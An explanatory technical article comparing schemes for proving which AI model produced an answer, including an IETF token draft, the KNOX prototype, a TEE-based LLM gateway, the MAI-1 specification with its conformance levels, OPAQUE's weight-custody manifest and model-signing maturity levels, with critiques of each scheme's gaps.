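AI agents often call other services and present an access token to show what they are allowed to do. Krishnan and colleagues propose adding evidence about the agent's model to that token. Version 00 of their draft has expired.

Each time the agent runs a model, the system adds an entry to an append-only log for that session. A TEE-based entry contains the agent's identity, hashes of the model, input, and output, and a quote. The root of a Merkle tree over the entries goes into the token as `inference_root`. The log stays outside the token because a quote is about 2 KB on Intel TDX and 4 KB on an NVIDIA GPU, and a session may have many entries. Two companion drafts cover who delegated the task and how the content changed. Each inference entry refers to an entry in the content log, and the output hashes in the two entries must match.

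A service that receives the token has to fetch the log entry, check its place in the tree and verify the quote to learn which model ran, because the root alone doesn't show this. Krishnan and colleagues expect auditors to do these checks later, rather than every service on every call. Once the token exists, the root prevents the operator from changing or deleting an entry unnoticed. It doesn't reveal a call that the operator never logged, because the root is still correct for the incomplete log.

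The draft also describes the model hash inconsistently. One description includes the weights, the architecture and the inference configuration, but another leaves out the configuration, so two programmers could produce different hashes for the same model. Neither description mentions the tokenizer or the system prompt.

### One quote for a whole run

KNOX is a research prototype for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled environments in which the EU's AI Act lets companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. It runs AI agents on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. A monitor in the same protected machine checks each action an agent proposes against an approved plan and records every proposed action, including those it doesn't allow.

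KNOX hashes a model's weights *w* once per run, and hashes the input *x* and output *y* of every call. It then signs H(*w*, *x*, *y*) together with the GPU's evidence. Each record also enters a hash chain:

c[i] = H( c[i−1] || seq[i] || m[i] )

Here *m*[i] is the hash of record *i*, and *seq*[i] is its position in the run. At the end of the run, KNOX requests one quote that covers the last value of the chain, a hash of how the records branch, and the public key for the signatures. The processor's signature therefore covers the record of every call, whereas an AIR receipt usually relies on a quote older than the answer. A regulator can recompute the chain to detect a missing or reordered record.

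This protection applies only to runs that finish. If the machine crashes or the host stops the process, KNOX loses the whole run, including any evidence already produced. An operator who disliked how a run was going could therefore stop it and start another, and the second run's evidence would be complete and valid.

Duddu and colleagues tested three executor models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Recording, hashing, signing and attestation together added at most 0.70% to inference time. That maximum came from a test with several agents working in parallel. With all four kinds of check running at once, the maximum was 0.42%.

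These figures exclude the initial hash of the weights. A model with 14 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 28 GB. Processing that much data would take around 40 seconds at the speed Tinfoil reported for building disk images, which includes the time to write them. The shortest runs in the KNOX tests took less than three seconds. The overhead therefore stays below 1% only if many runs share one weight hash or if the startup time is excluded.

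The figures also exclude the overhead of running the model in a TEE. Duddu and colleagues cite three benchmarks to put this overhead below 7%, but one of them, the H100 test by Wang, Waqas and Smith, found losses at least twice that large.

### When a gateway stands in between

Many applications send their requests to a gateway, such as OpenRouter or LiteLLM, which forwards them to one of several model providers. The gateway chooses the provider and the model, tries another if the first fails, and calculates the bill. The client's encrypted connection normally ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read and change both requests and responses.

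A gateway between the client and the attested server breaks both ways of tying an answer to a model. The server's attested channel ends at the gateway, so the client must trust the gateway's claim that it checked a quote. Receipts can fail even when the gateway is honest, because if it converts the request to another provider's format, the request hash no longer matches what the client sent. The client's nonce also reaches the server only if the gateway forwards it. Wang and Tian cite a study of 428 such gateways, which found some that inserted malicious code into answers or used login details that the researchers had planted as bait.

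Wang and Tian propose running the part of the gateway that handles readable text inside a TEE. The rest of the gateway still manages accounts and quotas, but it sees only encrypted data. The client verifies the TEE's quote and then sends a contract with each request. The contract lists:

- the providers, models and server addresses that the gateway may use
- the ones it must try first
- the failures after which it may switch to another
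- the maximum number of attempts
- a hash of the agreed price list

The operator has a signed policy in the same form. The protected program allows only the routes and switches that appear in both documents, and uses the lower of their two limits on attempts. For example, the contract might name provider A first and permit provider B only after a temporary failure such as a timeout. An answer from B is then acceptable if A timed out, but not if the gateway went straight to B or if A failed for a reason the contract does not cover.

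The program forwards the answer piece by piece and hashes the text as it goes. Once the client has received any text, the program can't switch providers, so an answer never mixes text from two providers. At the end, the program signs a record of every attempt, the token counts that the provider reported, the expected charge and the hash of the full answer. The client compares this hash with its own and recalculates the charge. In one test, someone deleted provider A's failed attempt from the record and left only provider B's answer, and the client's software rejected the record. If the operator withholds the record, the text that the client received is still authentic, but the client can't confirm that the answer is complete.

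On a single Apple computer without a TEE, the protected path added 0.44 milliseconds at the 95th percentile to requests sent one at a time. Its peak rate was 10,650 requests per second, 79% of an ordinary gateway's. The program also ran in a Nitro enclave, where it completed 30 real requests to a model labelled gpt-5.5. The contracts for these requests each allowed only one route, so the test didn't cover switching between providers.

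The evidence can prove that the gateway asked the right company for "gpt-5.5" and returned the answer unchanged, but not which model the company ran. To extend the proof to the model, the protected program would have to verify the provider's own attestation quote, as Tinfoil's router does for the model servers behind it, and include the result in the signed record. This is possible only if the provider offers attested inference.

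## What must a deployer produce at each level of MAI-1?

An inference receipt leaves the parties who use it to decide matters such as who must check it, how often the deployer must produce new evidence and how long to keep the records. *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (Fields, 2026) sets rules for all of these. It combines hardware evidence, measurements of the model and a record of the model's origin in one signed token, and defines three conformance levels, C0, C1 and C2.

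### A draft by one author

MAI-1 is a February 2026 draft by a single author, Ryan Fields. He calls it a "normative specification", but no standards body appears to have adopted it. Its token uses IETF formats, and Fields describes submission to the IETF as a future step. No outside company appears to use MAI-1, and no independent review or later version seems to be public.

The draft belongs to what Fields calls the "Auburn Patent Family". *Auburn Governance Stack (AGS-1)* describes a series of 45 documents built around MAI-1, 17 of them published. MAI-1 itself also has unpublished parts, held in a private version: the Merkle tree algorithm, the method for setting some of the limits on the model's health, and the rules for accrediting testers.

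The licence allows non-commercial academic use, but forbids modified versions and any commercial use without Fields's permission. It mentions financial institutions that use the framework for compliance. Fields also supplies contract clauses that would require vendors to conform to MAI-1, so a vendor bound by these clauses would need a licence from him to comply.

### Three layers in one token

The deployer runs a network endpoint that accepts a nonce and returns an Entity Attestation Token, signed with a key held in a TEE. Suppose a lender uses a 70-billion-parameter model to recommend whether to approve loan applications. Its token might contain these invented values, with some fields left out:

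```
Layer 1: platform
  TEE type              Intel TDX
  hardware quote        5f21c8...
  firmware hashes       a07e..., 19bd...
  boot seed             c3384f...
  GPU quote             77d0e2...         (optional)

Layer 2: model state
  weights hash          91d05e...
  configuration hash    4be6a1...
  architecture          dense-70b
  entropy               0.67              floor 0.40
  gradient stability    0.00              maximum 0.05
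  drift                 0.02              maximum 0.05
  coherence energy      1.31              band 0.90 to 1.60
  status                GREEN

Layer 3: provenance
  log receipt           d81b07...
  bill of materials     CycloneDX, 3c95ff...
  training data hash    e64a20...

Execution context
  inference ID          7f3a91c2-...
  time                  13 July 2026, 12:00:00 UTC
  nonce                 c41e0b...
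  profile and level     MAI-1-v1.0, C1
```

Layer 1 holds the hardware evidence. Layer 2 identifies the model and reports its "health", using metrics explained below. Layer 3 contains a receipt showing that somebody registered the model's hashes in a transparency log. It also refers to a bill of materials, which lists the model's parts and their licences.

Fields builds a Merkle tree over the three layers of evidence, so the tree's root differs from a model root hash. An auditor should be able to check one metric with an inclusion proof, without seeing the rest of the token. Each layer's hash would have to be the root of a smaller tree; otherwise, the auditor would need the whole layer.

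Each answer comes with a *decision receipt*, MAI-1's version of an inference receipt. It contains:

- a hash of the answer
- the inference ID
- the Merkle root of the token, and an address where the full token is available
- the time, the nonce and the model's health status
- a signature from the key that signed the token

Unlike an AIR receipt, the MAI-1 receipt contains no hash of the request. If the model answers "Decline" to two applicants, both receipts contain the same output hash. A lender could then show one applicant the other's receipt, and the applicant couldn't tell from it which application the model had read. The lender's own records would have to link each inference ID to an application, and MAI-1 doesn't protect those records.

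### The health metrics

MAI-1 requires four metrics at every level and a fifth, temperature, at C2.

| Metric | What it measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How varied the model's recent outputs are | A minimum |
| Gradient stability | Whether small changes in the model's parameters grow over time | A maximum |
| Drift | How far outputs have moved from those seen in validation | A maximum |
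| Coherence energy | How much the model's internal representations differ from one another | A minimum and a maximum |
| Temperature | Heat in the GPU's cache memory | A maximum |

Drift is the easiest to illustrate. MAI-1 measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current output distribution *P* and the distribution *P₀* from validation:

D = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / P₀(x) )

Suppose the lender's model approved 70% of applications in validation and approves 50% this week. Drift is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. This exceeds the maximum of 0.05 in the sample token, so the status changes from GREEN to YELLOW, and to RED if the breach continues. A change in the model could produce this figure, but so could an increase in applicants with poor credit, so someone still has to find the cause.

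The example treats approval and refusal as the only outputs. Another lender could calculate drift over every word the model writes and get a very different number. Fields specifies which metrics to report but leaves the calculation method open so that the method can improve. Two lenders therefore can't compare their figures unless they have agreed on a method.

Coherence energy has the same problem. Fields (2026), in *The Model State Attestation Framework*, a paper on the theory behind MAI-1, defines it as the sum of squared differences between linked pairs of internal representations:

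E = Σ ‖f(i) − f(j)‖²

The result depends on which pairs the programmer links, and MAI-1 doesn't specify them.

Gradient stability has a more serious flaw: it isn't meaningful for a model that has finished training. MAI-1 uses the Lyapunov exponent λ of the parameters, which is the rate at which a small difference between two versions of them grows. A difference of size *d* becomes roughly *d* × e^(λt) after time *t*. If the lender's weights are frozen, the difference stays at *d*, so λ is exactly zero. The metric passes whenever the maximum λ is zero or higher, so a model with frozen weights always passes, whatever it is doing.

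The other two documents don't solve this. *CTS-1 MAI-1 Conformance Test Suite* (Fields, 2026) replaces the exponent with the size of the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights. *The Model State Attestation Framework* compares each training step's gradient with its recent average and treats a ratio above about 10 as a fault. A server that only answers requests computes no training gradients. The metric could help with models that keep learning after deployment, but MAI-1 requires it for all models.

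Temperature matters because overheated memory can corrupt the weights or the measurements. Fields derives the maximum temperature partly from JESD79-5B, a standard for DDR5 main memory. The GPU caches he wants to monitor use SRAM, a different kind of memory, so the deployer would have to rely on the chip manufacturer's figures.

The token contains both the measurements and their limits, so anyone can see whether a value has crossed its limit. Fields argues that this stops deployers from grading themselves. But it does so only if the verifier gets the approved limits from someone other than the deployer, who could otherwise loosen a limit and then report GREEN. The token also doesn't include how long a drift warning must last before the status becomes RED, so a verifier can't always recompute the status.

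Fields says the metrics detect known precursors of model failure, but the MAI-1 draft reports no experiment testing whether they predict failures.

### What the three levels require

Each level includes the requirements of the level below it.

| Requirement | C0: research and development | C1: commercial use | C2: regulated, insured or federal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing key | The deployer, in ordinary software if it wishes | A TEE | A TEE |
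| Hardware evidence | Present in the token, but nobody has to verify it | A quote that the manufacturer's service can verify | Also separately verified GPU evidence |
| Health metrics | Four | Four, with temperature recommended | All five |
| How often | No set interval | At least once an hour | For every answer |
| Decision receipts | Not listed | For every answer | For every answer, with links to tokens checked in both directions |
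| Who verifies the tokens | The deployer | An independent service | An independent service |
| Who runs the conformance tests | The deployer | An independent tester | An independent tester |
| Retention | No minimum | 7 years | The longest period that any applicable rule requires |
| Adversarial tests | None | Replayed tokens | Simulated health breaches, invalid quotes, wrong clocks, replays and altered tokens |

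C0 shows only that the deployer can produce a token in the right format. The measurements in it could be invented, and Fields excludes C0 as evidence for regulators, insurers or buyers. C1 adds the hardware key and outside verification. C2 adds evidence for every answer and tests of whether the system responds correctly when something goes wrong.

### The lender at each level

Assume that the lender's model gives 4,800 answers a day, or 200 an hour.

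**At C0**, while the system is still in development, the lender produces:

- a working endpoint that returns a complete token
- the four metrics and their limits
- a public key for checking the signature

**At C1**, it also produces:

- a certificate chain from the signing key to Intel or AMD, and a verifiable hardware quote
- new measurements at least 24 times a day
- 4,800 decision receipts a day
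- proof that the model's hashes are in a transparency log
- results from an independent verification service
- a report from an independent tester
- seven years of records, which would include about 12.3 million receipts

**At C2**, which MAI-1 requires in regulated sectors such as lending, it also produces:

- 4,800 full tokens a day, each with new measurements
- GPU evidence and temperature readings
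- results of the adversarial tests
- an export of the evidence for the regulator

Fields lists a retention period of ten years for the EU's AI Act, during which the lender would accumulate about 17.5 million tokens. At the quote sizes that Krishnan and colleagues give, one Intel quote and two GPU quotes together take about 10 KB, so the quotes alone would fill roughly 175 GB, which is cheap to store. Calculating the metrics for every answer could cost more, but MAI-1 includes no estimate of this.

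The lender's model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it would need at least two H100s, but the token's published list of fields has room for only one GPU's quote. C2 refers to an IETF format that can combine several pieces of evidence, but MAI-1 doesn't show where the combined evidence goes.

The hash of the training data is also mandatory, even at C0. A lender that downloaded an open-weight model doesn't have the training data, so it can't compute this hash. Unless the developer supplies the hash, the token is incomplete, and MAI-1 requires verifiers to reject incomplete tokens.

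C1's rules on receipts conflict with its hourly schedule. Each receipt must contain the same inference ID as the token it refers to, and each ID is unique to one answer. If the lender produces one token an hour, only one of the 200 receipts from that hour can match it. The mismatch rule would make the other 199 invalid and treat them as RED. The lender could avoid this by issuing a token for every answer and reusing the latest hourly measurements, but C2 is supposed to be the level that adds that requirement for a token per answer.

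Even at C2, where the deployer must produce new evidence for every answer, the hardware quote usually dates from startup. This is also true of AIR, though MAI-1 also requires a new quote after any change to the platform.

### Who decides whether a deployer passes

MAI-1 doesn't give partial or conditional passes at any level. A lender that meets every C2 requirement except the temperature readings fails C2, but it can fix the problem and apply again. RED tokens don't automatically cause a failure. In one C2 test, the tester pushes a metric past its limit, and the system passes only if it reports the breach.

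Fields divides the work among three roles. The *implementer* builds the system. The *conformance testing entity* runs the tests and signs a report. At C1 and C2, it cannot have any financial relationship with the implementer apart from the test. The *governance authority*, which could be a regulator or an insurer, reviews the tester's work and makes the final decision without repeating the tests.

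The report records the level, the result of each test, the system tested, the tester's identity and accreditation, and an expiry date. Fields recommends that reports expire after 12 months at C1 and 6 months at C2. MAI-1 doesn't name any organisation that has agreed to act as a tester or a governance authority. The accreditation rules are private, so a buyer can't judge what a tester's accreditation is worth.

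CTS-1 has much shorter periods. A test result is valid for 90 days at C0, 30 days at C1 and 7 days at C2. The two sets of periods could work together if an independent tester examined the system once or twice a year and automated tests ran every month or week. Fields doesn't say whether he intends this. A contract that requires "current C2 conformance" could therefore be read as accepting a report up to six months old or as requiring a test from the past week.

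### The companion test suite

CTS-1 turns MAI-1's requirements into individual checks, called *assertions*. For example, assertion AS-CR-EC-03 requires the nonce in the token to match the one the tester sent. Fields gives the total as 45 but lists 44, apparently because the summary includes six tests of behaviour and the list only five. Of the 44 listed, 24 apply at C0, 39 at C1 and all at C2.

The tests run in a fixed order:

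1. *Structure.* The token has the right format and every mandatory field.
2. *Cryptography.* The signature, certificates, nonce and Merkle root are correct.
3. *Meaning.* The values are possible and consistent. A negative entropy fails, as does a GREEN status beside a breached limit.
4. *Behaviour.* The system responds correctly over time, for instance by producing a new boot seed after a restart. These tests apply only at C1 and C2.

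If one stage fails, the later ones do not run, because there is no point in interpreting values whose signature is wrong. Fields plans more than 370 test cases, over half with faulty input, plus at least 10,000 automatically generated tokens per run at C2.

At C2, the tester also runs a statistical test on the health metrics. After each reading, it computes the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the readings so far are if the system meets its limit with how probable they are if it doesn't. The tester stops once the ratio is high enough to pass the system or low enough to fail it. Fields sets the chance of a wrong pass and of a wrong fail at 1% each. In the standard version of this method, the system then passes when the ratio reaches 99 and fails when it drops to 1/99. Fields keeps his own formulas private, but he sets a maximum of 100 to 300 readings, depending on the metric.

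This method can detect a metric that regularly crosses its limit, but Fields acknowledges that a system will pass if it consistently reports made-up values on the right side of the limit. The hardware key makes such faking harder only if somebody has confirmed that the attested software actually calculates the metrics.

CTS-1 also makes temperature mandatory at C1, where MAI-1 only recommends it, and expects a boot counter and a model ID that aren't in MAI-1's list of fields. A deployer could therefore follow MAI-1 exactly and still fail the companion test suite.

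At every level, the tester must submit altered tokens and confirm that the implementation rejects them. These tests suit the verifier's software, which CTS-1 can also test, but not a deployer's. The lender's endpoint produces tokens but has no function for receiving them, so the lender would need either its own verifier or an exemption.

Fields says that anyone with access to the endpoint can run CTS-1 without the vendor's cooperation. That is plausible for the format and signature checks, but an outsider can't restart the lender's server or force a health breach. Also, the detailed procedures and test data are in the private version.

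### What MAI-1 borrows from older certification schemes

Fields modelled the levels on two schemes, FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria. The first is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. The second is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. The middle column below follows his account of both schemes.

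| Borrowed idea | In the older scheme | In MAI-1 and CTS-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | In FIPS 140-3, the weakest area sets the overall level. In Common Criteria, every part must pass. | One failed requirement fails the whole level |
| Numbered assertions | FIPS 140-3 pairs each requirement with evidence from the vendor and a procedure for the tester | The assertions are public, but the detailed evidence rules and procedures are private |
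| Rising assurance | Common Criteria has seven levels, from simple functional tests to mathematical proof | C0 corresponds roughly to level 1, C1 to level 3 and C2 to level 4 |
| A general profile and a specific claim | A Common Criteria profile covers a class of products, and each vendor states how its product meets it | MAI-1 is the profile, and each deployer submits a statement of what its system supports |
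| Independent laboratories | Accredited laboratories do the testing | Independent testers, with no public rules for accreditation |

Fields rejects the older schemes' slow, manual approach. He says a level 4 evaluation under Common Criteria costs from $80,000 to more than $750,000 and takes 7 to 24 months. The certificate covers one exact configuration, so a vendor that installs a security patch may lose its certified status. AI models and their servers change often, so CTS-1 uses automated tests that a deployer can repeat after every update.

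The comparison with Common Criteria level 4 is generous, because that level, by Fields's own description, includes a review of part of the source code. None of the published CTS-1 assertions requires anyone to read code, although C2 testers get access through diagnostic interfaces. This is a serious omission for attested inference, because a quote alone can't show whether the software calculated the weights hash it reported or copied it. The published assertions also don't require the tester to recompute the hash from the model's files.

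Unlike the older schemes, MAI-1 also has no institutions yet to back a claim of C2 conformance. A buyer trusts a FIPS 140-3 certificate partly because a government programme accredits the laboratories and reviews their results.

### Gaps in the binding

*The Merkle root.* Each receipt identifies its token by the Merkle root, but outsiders can't compute that root because the algorithm is private. Three layers are enough to create ambiguity. If h1, h2 and h3 are their hashes, the rules in *RFC 9162* give:

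root = H( 0x01 || H( 0x01 || h1 || h2 ) || h3 )

Some other systems, including Bitcoin, duplicate the last hash when the number of items is odd, which would give a different root. The token's published fields don't include the root, so a verifier can't read it there.

The signature still protects the whole token against changes. But a verifier can match a receipt to a token only by comparing inference IDs. If faulty or dishonest software signed two tokens with the same ID, the verifier couldn't tell which one the receipt referred to. CTS-1 requires testers to recompute the root from C1 upwards, which is impossible without the private version. Fields lists the tree algorithm among the things that should be standardised.

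Requirements 6.1 and 6.3 require the signing key to be inside a TEE, and the draft treats any system that breaks the rules in that section as non-compliant. Level C0 nevertheless waives this requirement. C0 is presumably meant as an exception, but the draft should state this because the specification allows only pass or fail.

Under requirement 6.3, the hardware manufacturer must also certify the signing key. Intel and AMD certify the keys that sign quotes, but they don't normally certify a key that the deployer's software generates inside a virtual machine. The usual solution is to put the public key in the report data, as AIR does. MAI-1 requires the key to be "bound" to the platform evidence but doesn't explain how, so an auditor wouldn't know where to look for it.

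Layer 2 has fields for hashes of the weights and the configuration, but no separate fields for the tokenizer, chat template or system prompt. Suppose the lender's system prompt tells the model to recommend refusal when an applicant's debt payments exceed 40% of income, and someone changes this to 30%. The weights hash stays the same. MAI-1 doesn't specify what the configuration hash covers, so that hash changes only if the lender chose to include the prompt in it.

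More applicants would now be refused, so the drift metric might eventually trigger a warning. But the token wouldn't show what had changed, and an applicant who disputed the decision would have no evidence of which prompt the model used. An adapter is covered slightly better, since Layer 3 has an optional hash for fine-tuning changes.

### The draft's own limits, and the case for it

Fields acknowledges that MAI-1 doesn't show that an answer is correct, safe or unbiased. A model can pass every health check while systematically discriminating against a protected group, which is a central concern in lending. Physical attacks can also defeat a TEE.

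He also describes a "measurement gap". The same model may occupy GPU memory differently each time a server loads it, so hashes of that memory might not match. Current practice is to hash the model file during loading instead.

Fields goes too far when he says that Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can decide, rules out any guarantee of safe behaviour. The theorem applies to programs in general. A model with frozen weights and a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so checking them all is possible in principle, though there are far too many to check in practice.

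The best defence of MAI-1 is Fields's comparison with financial auditing. An audit doesn't guarantee that a company will stay solvent, but it creates records that an outsider can check and that are hard to rewrite later. If an applicant challenged a loan refusal two years afterwards, a lender with working C2 evidence could produce a signed hash of the answer, the reported hash of the weights and the hardware evidence for the machine, in addition to its own unsigned logs. MAI-1 also assigns responsibilities that AIR leaves open, including who must check the evidence and how long to keep it.

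A revised version could fix the main flaws by adopting the tree rules from *RFC 9162*, applying the gradient metric only to models that are still learning, and adding hashes for the request and the system prompt. Under the current licence, however, others need Fields's consent to publish a modified version.

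## How do other schemes grade the evidence?

MAI-1's levels depend mainly on how much evidence a deployer produces about its own system. Other schemes base theirs on the tests a program passes, the risk of an action, or the history of a model's files.

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) comes from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE released it as a developer preview with a Python library and a public test suite. In the September 2026 Agentic AI Foundation post *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes WCM as one proposed approach and says the specification has not reached version 1.0. OPAQUE (2026) had announced in July that it was joining the foundation, so the post is a member's account of its own work, not an endorsement by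 a standards body.

### Releasing a model's key only to approved machines

WCM is meant for developers whose customers want to run a confidential model on their own servers, for example in a cloud that must stay within one country. Without WCM, the developer has only a contract to control what happens to the weights once they leave its data centre. Under WCM, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed. The developer is therefore checking the customer's server, whereas in the earlier examples a customer checked a provider's.

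The manifest contains the conditions. It identifies the weights and lists both the hardware evidence that a machine must supply and the approved measurements of the serving software. The developer and a *custodian*, which runs the service holding the decryption key, both sign the manifest. It can also refer to an OpenSSF model signature.

Suppose a developer licenses a medical model to a hospital. The exchange works like this:

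1. The developer and the custodian sign the manifest. The custodian sets its key service, the *broker*, to accept that particular manifest.
2. The hospital starts the serving software in a TEE, and the software asks the broker for a nonce, which WCM calls a *challenge*.
3. The software obtains evidence from the CPU, and from the GPU if the manifest requires it. The evidence covers the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key, called the *transport key*.
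4. The broker checks the certificate chains, the signatures, the revocation status and the challenge. It also compares the measurement with the approved list.
5. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key with the transport key and sends it. This is the *sealed key*.
6. The software opens the sealed key with the private half of the transport key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

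The transport key prevents a relay attack, in which an administrator at the hospital runs modified software and forwards evidence from an approved server elsewhere. The broker would accept the evidence, but it would seal the model's key to the approved server's transport key, so the modified software could not unseal the model's key.

The first step matters because a valid signature doesn't make a manifest authoritative. The hospital could write a manifest that approves any software and sign it with its own keys. The broker would reject that manifest only because it already knows which one to use.

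The serving software must renew its authorisation at regular intervals. If the authorisation lapses, the software must stop answering and wipe the model's key, so the developer can withdraw access later. In the Agentic AI Foundation post, Siddique notes that this needs a suitable source of time, and that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove the key has gone from memory. He also warns that an approved measurement doesn't make the software safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, it can still export them after passing every check.

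The exchange doesn't tie any particular answer to the weights, so a patient or doctor would still need an inference receipt or an encrypted channel.

### What the WCM test suite shows

The test suite has 91 checks in four levels, according to Help Net Security: 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. About three quarters of the checks therefore belong to the first two levels. Siddique lists four areas that the suite covers:

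- the signatures on the manifest
- the broker's decision to release or withhold the key
- custody of the key while the software is running
- the lineage of models derived from the original

The list and the counts don't establish that each level adds one of these areas, though that would be natural. A buyer also can't learn from them what a deployer must do to reach a given level. A buyer who wants "WCM level 3" should therefore set out the requirements in the contract and name a version of the specification, especially since the text may change before version 1.0.

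A pass shows that a program makes the right decisions on the suite's artificial inputs. The suite's CPU evidence chains to synthetic root certificates instead of Intel's or AMD's. The suite doesn't check GPU signatures, so a broker that accepted forged GPU reports could still pass all 91 checks. Siddique calls the suite a self-test and distinguishes it from independent certification.

The public example has similar limits. It runs the broker and the serving software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of the library, the broker released the key if the software's measurement was on the approved list. When he supplied a different measurement and left the manifest unchanged, the broker withheld the key and returned the reason. The run tests the policy decision, but the example loads no model and uses no TEE.

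OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of its library gave identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs address the main gap in the test suite, but OPAQUE ran and reported them itself. The matching builds suggest that others can reproduce the library from its source. Because both builds use the same library, they test the clarity of the specification less well than two separately written implementations would.

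A developer therefore needs both a pass on the suite and a separate test on the machine that will hold the weights before trusting a deployment. The WCM level reflects only the suite result. Even together, the two can't detect a signing key that an attacker has extracted from a chip, because signatures made with it are valid. This risk is especially relevant to WCM because the customer that the developer wants to guard against may own the server and have physical access to it.

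### Levels based on the risk of an action

Krishnan and colleagues grade what the relying party checks rather than what the deployer produces. The relying party is the service that receives an AI agent's access token. It uses the risk of the requested action to decide how much of the delegation, content history and model evidence to check.

| Risk | Example | Delegation | Content history | Model evidence |
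|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading data | Checked immediately | Skipped | Skipped |
| Medium | Creating or updating data | Checked immediately | Cached proof | Skipped |
| High | Financial decisions | Checked immediately | Full check | TEE quote |
| Critical | Regulatory and other high-stakes decisions | Checked immediately | Full check | TEE quote and zero-knowledge proof |

This saves work where a mistake would do little harm. A service that shows an agent a calendar doesn't need to fetch and verify a hardware quote, while one that approves a loan does. But the examples classify actions by type, which can be a poor guide to harm. Changing a patient's medication list counts as updating data, so a service that followed the table literally would not check which model proposed the change.

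Large language models cannot meet the critical level because they are far above the draft's size limit for zero-knowledge proofs. Even for smaller models, the proofs are slow. The draft allows a system to add the proof after the answer, but then a service has to either delay a critical action or take it before the proof exists.

At the high level, one passage requires each quote to contain a hash of the input and output it covers, but another allows operators to cache quotes and reuse them as long as the machine's measurement hasn't changed. A cached quote contains the hash of an earlier input and output, so a verifier that follows the first passage would reject it. If a verifier accepts it, the quote is evidence about the machine but not about the new answer.

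The draft's sample policy for financial actions requires every entry in the agent's inference log to contain TEE evidence, either alone or combined with a zero-knowledge proof. An empty log passes because it has no entries to check. A second sample rule closes this gap by requiring evidence for every model output listed in the content history, so a service needs both rules. Krishnan and colleagues also advise regulated services to refuse requests when the inference log is unavailable. Lower-risk services may continue and record that they skipped the check.

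*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) assigns tiers to agents instead of actions, with more oversight for more capable agents. This is simpler to administer, but a capable agent may spend most of its time on harmless tasks, and a simple one may occasionally make an important decision. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from January, intended to be informational, and it expires on 30 July 2026.

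Levels can also depend on the attacker a system should withstand. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls, covering 31 methods of attack, to protect model weights from organised criminals and insiders. RAND expects a company to be able to introduce the controls in 6 to 12 months. RAND's level identifies the attackers the controls are meant to stop, whereas a buyer who reads "C1" has to work that out from the requirements. However, SL3 aims to prevent theft and doesn't grade evidence of which model produced an answer.

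### Maturity levels for signed models

The Coalition for Secure AI defines three maturity levels for signing models, which describe how much a recipient can learn about a model's history from its signature.

At level 1, the developer signs the model as a single object, without describing its contents. A hospital that buys a medical model can confirm that the files are the ones the developer signed.

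Level 2 adds links between signed models. If the vendor fine-tuned an open-weight model, the hospital can trace the new model back to the original developer's signature.

At level 3, the signed record also describes how the vendor made the model and what properties it has, in a format that a program can read. The hospital's software could then reject a model trained on data that the hospital doesn't trust.

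These signed records can contain three types of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives something like a test score. Each claim is made by a named signer, whom the recipient must decide whether to trust. The signature doesn't prevent false claims, but a recipient who discovers one can stop trusting its signer.

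A vendor can therefore reach level 3 by describing its own model in more detail, without any outside check. None of the levels requires a TEE or evidence about a running server, so they can only help a verifier decide which model root hash to expect.

The levels also don't cover when a model is signed. The paper recommends signing a model as soon as it is trained, because an insider could change the files before publication, and verifying the signature again just before loading the weights. A developer who follows this advice at level 1 may be better protected against an insider than one who signs a detailed level 3 record only at release.

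### What rises with the level

The table compares three schemes on five properties that affect how far a verifier can rely on the evidence. The published counts of checks don't provide enough information to include WCM.

| Property | MAI-1, C0 to C2 | Krishnan and colleagues, low to critical | Coalition for Secure AI, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the signing key | Ordinary software allowed at C0; TEE from C1 | Hardware signature needed from high | Does not rise |
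| What the evidence covers | Adds separately verified GPU evidence and a fifth health metric at C2 | Adds content history at medium and the model at high | Adds the model's ancestors, then its production and properties |
| How often the deployer produces it | No set interval, then hourly, then for every answer | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| Independence of the checker | Deployer at C0; outside party from C1 | Does not rise | Does not rise |
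| Severity of testing | Replayed tokens at C1; simulated faults at C2 | Does not rise | Does not rise |

In all three schemes, only the coverage of the evidence increases at higher levels. MAI-1 adds evidence about the machine, Krishnan and colleagues add evidence about the model and the task, and the Coalition for Secure AI adds evidence about the model's history. Only MAI-1 also makes the checker more independent. No scheme adds the tokenizer, the chat template or the system prompt as a separate requirement at a higher level.

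Because of these differences, a claim in one scheme can't be converted into a level in another. For example, a model with a level 3 signed history could run on a server with no TEE, and a server that meets C2 could run a model whose developer never published a signature.

### One ladder or separate grades?

A single ladder of levels is easy to use. A hospital can put "C1 or higher" in a tender without employing anyone who can read an attestation quote, and a regulator can require the same level from every lender. Vendors also can't advertise only the one property on which they do well.

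A ladder also has a technical justification, because some properties provide little assurance without others. If a deployer holds the signing key in ordinary software, producing evidence for every answer gives a dishonest deployer more opportunities to sign false records. An outside verifier can confirm that the signatures are valid, but not that the measurements are true. A ladder that requires a TEE before it requires more frequent evidence rules out this combination.

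The main argument against a ladder is that the five properties can vary separately, and different users need different ones. A patient who disputes a dose needs evidence about one answer, while a developer who sends weights to a customer's server cares more about the hardware and the power to withdraw access. An all-or-nothing ladder also hides the reason for a low grade, because a system that misses one minor requirement can get the same level as one that misses most of them.

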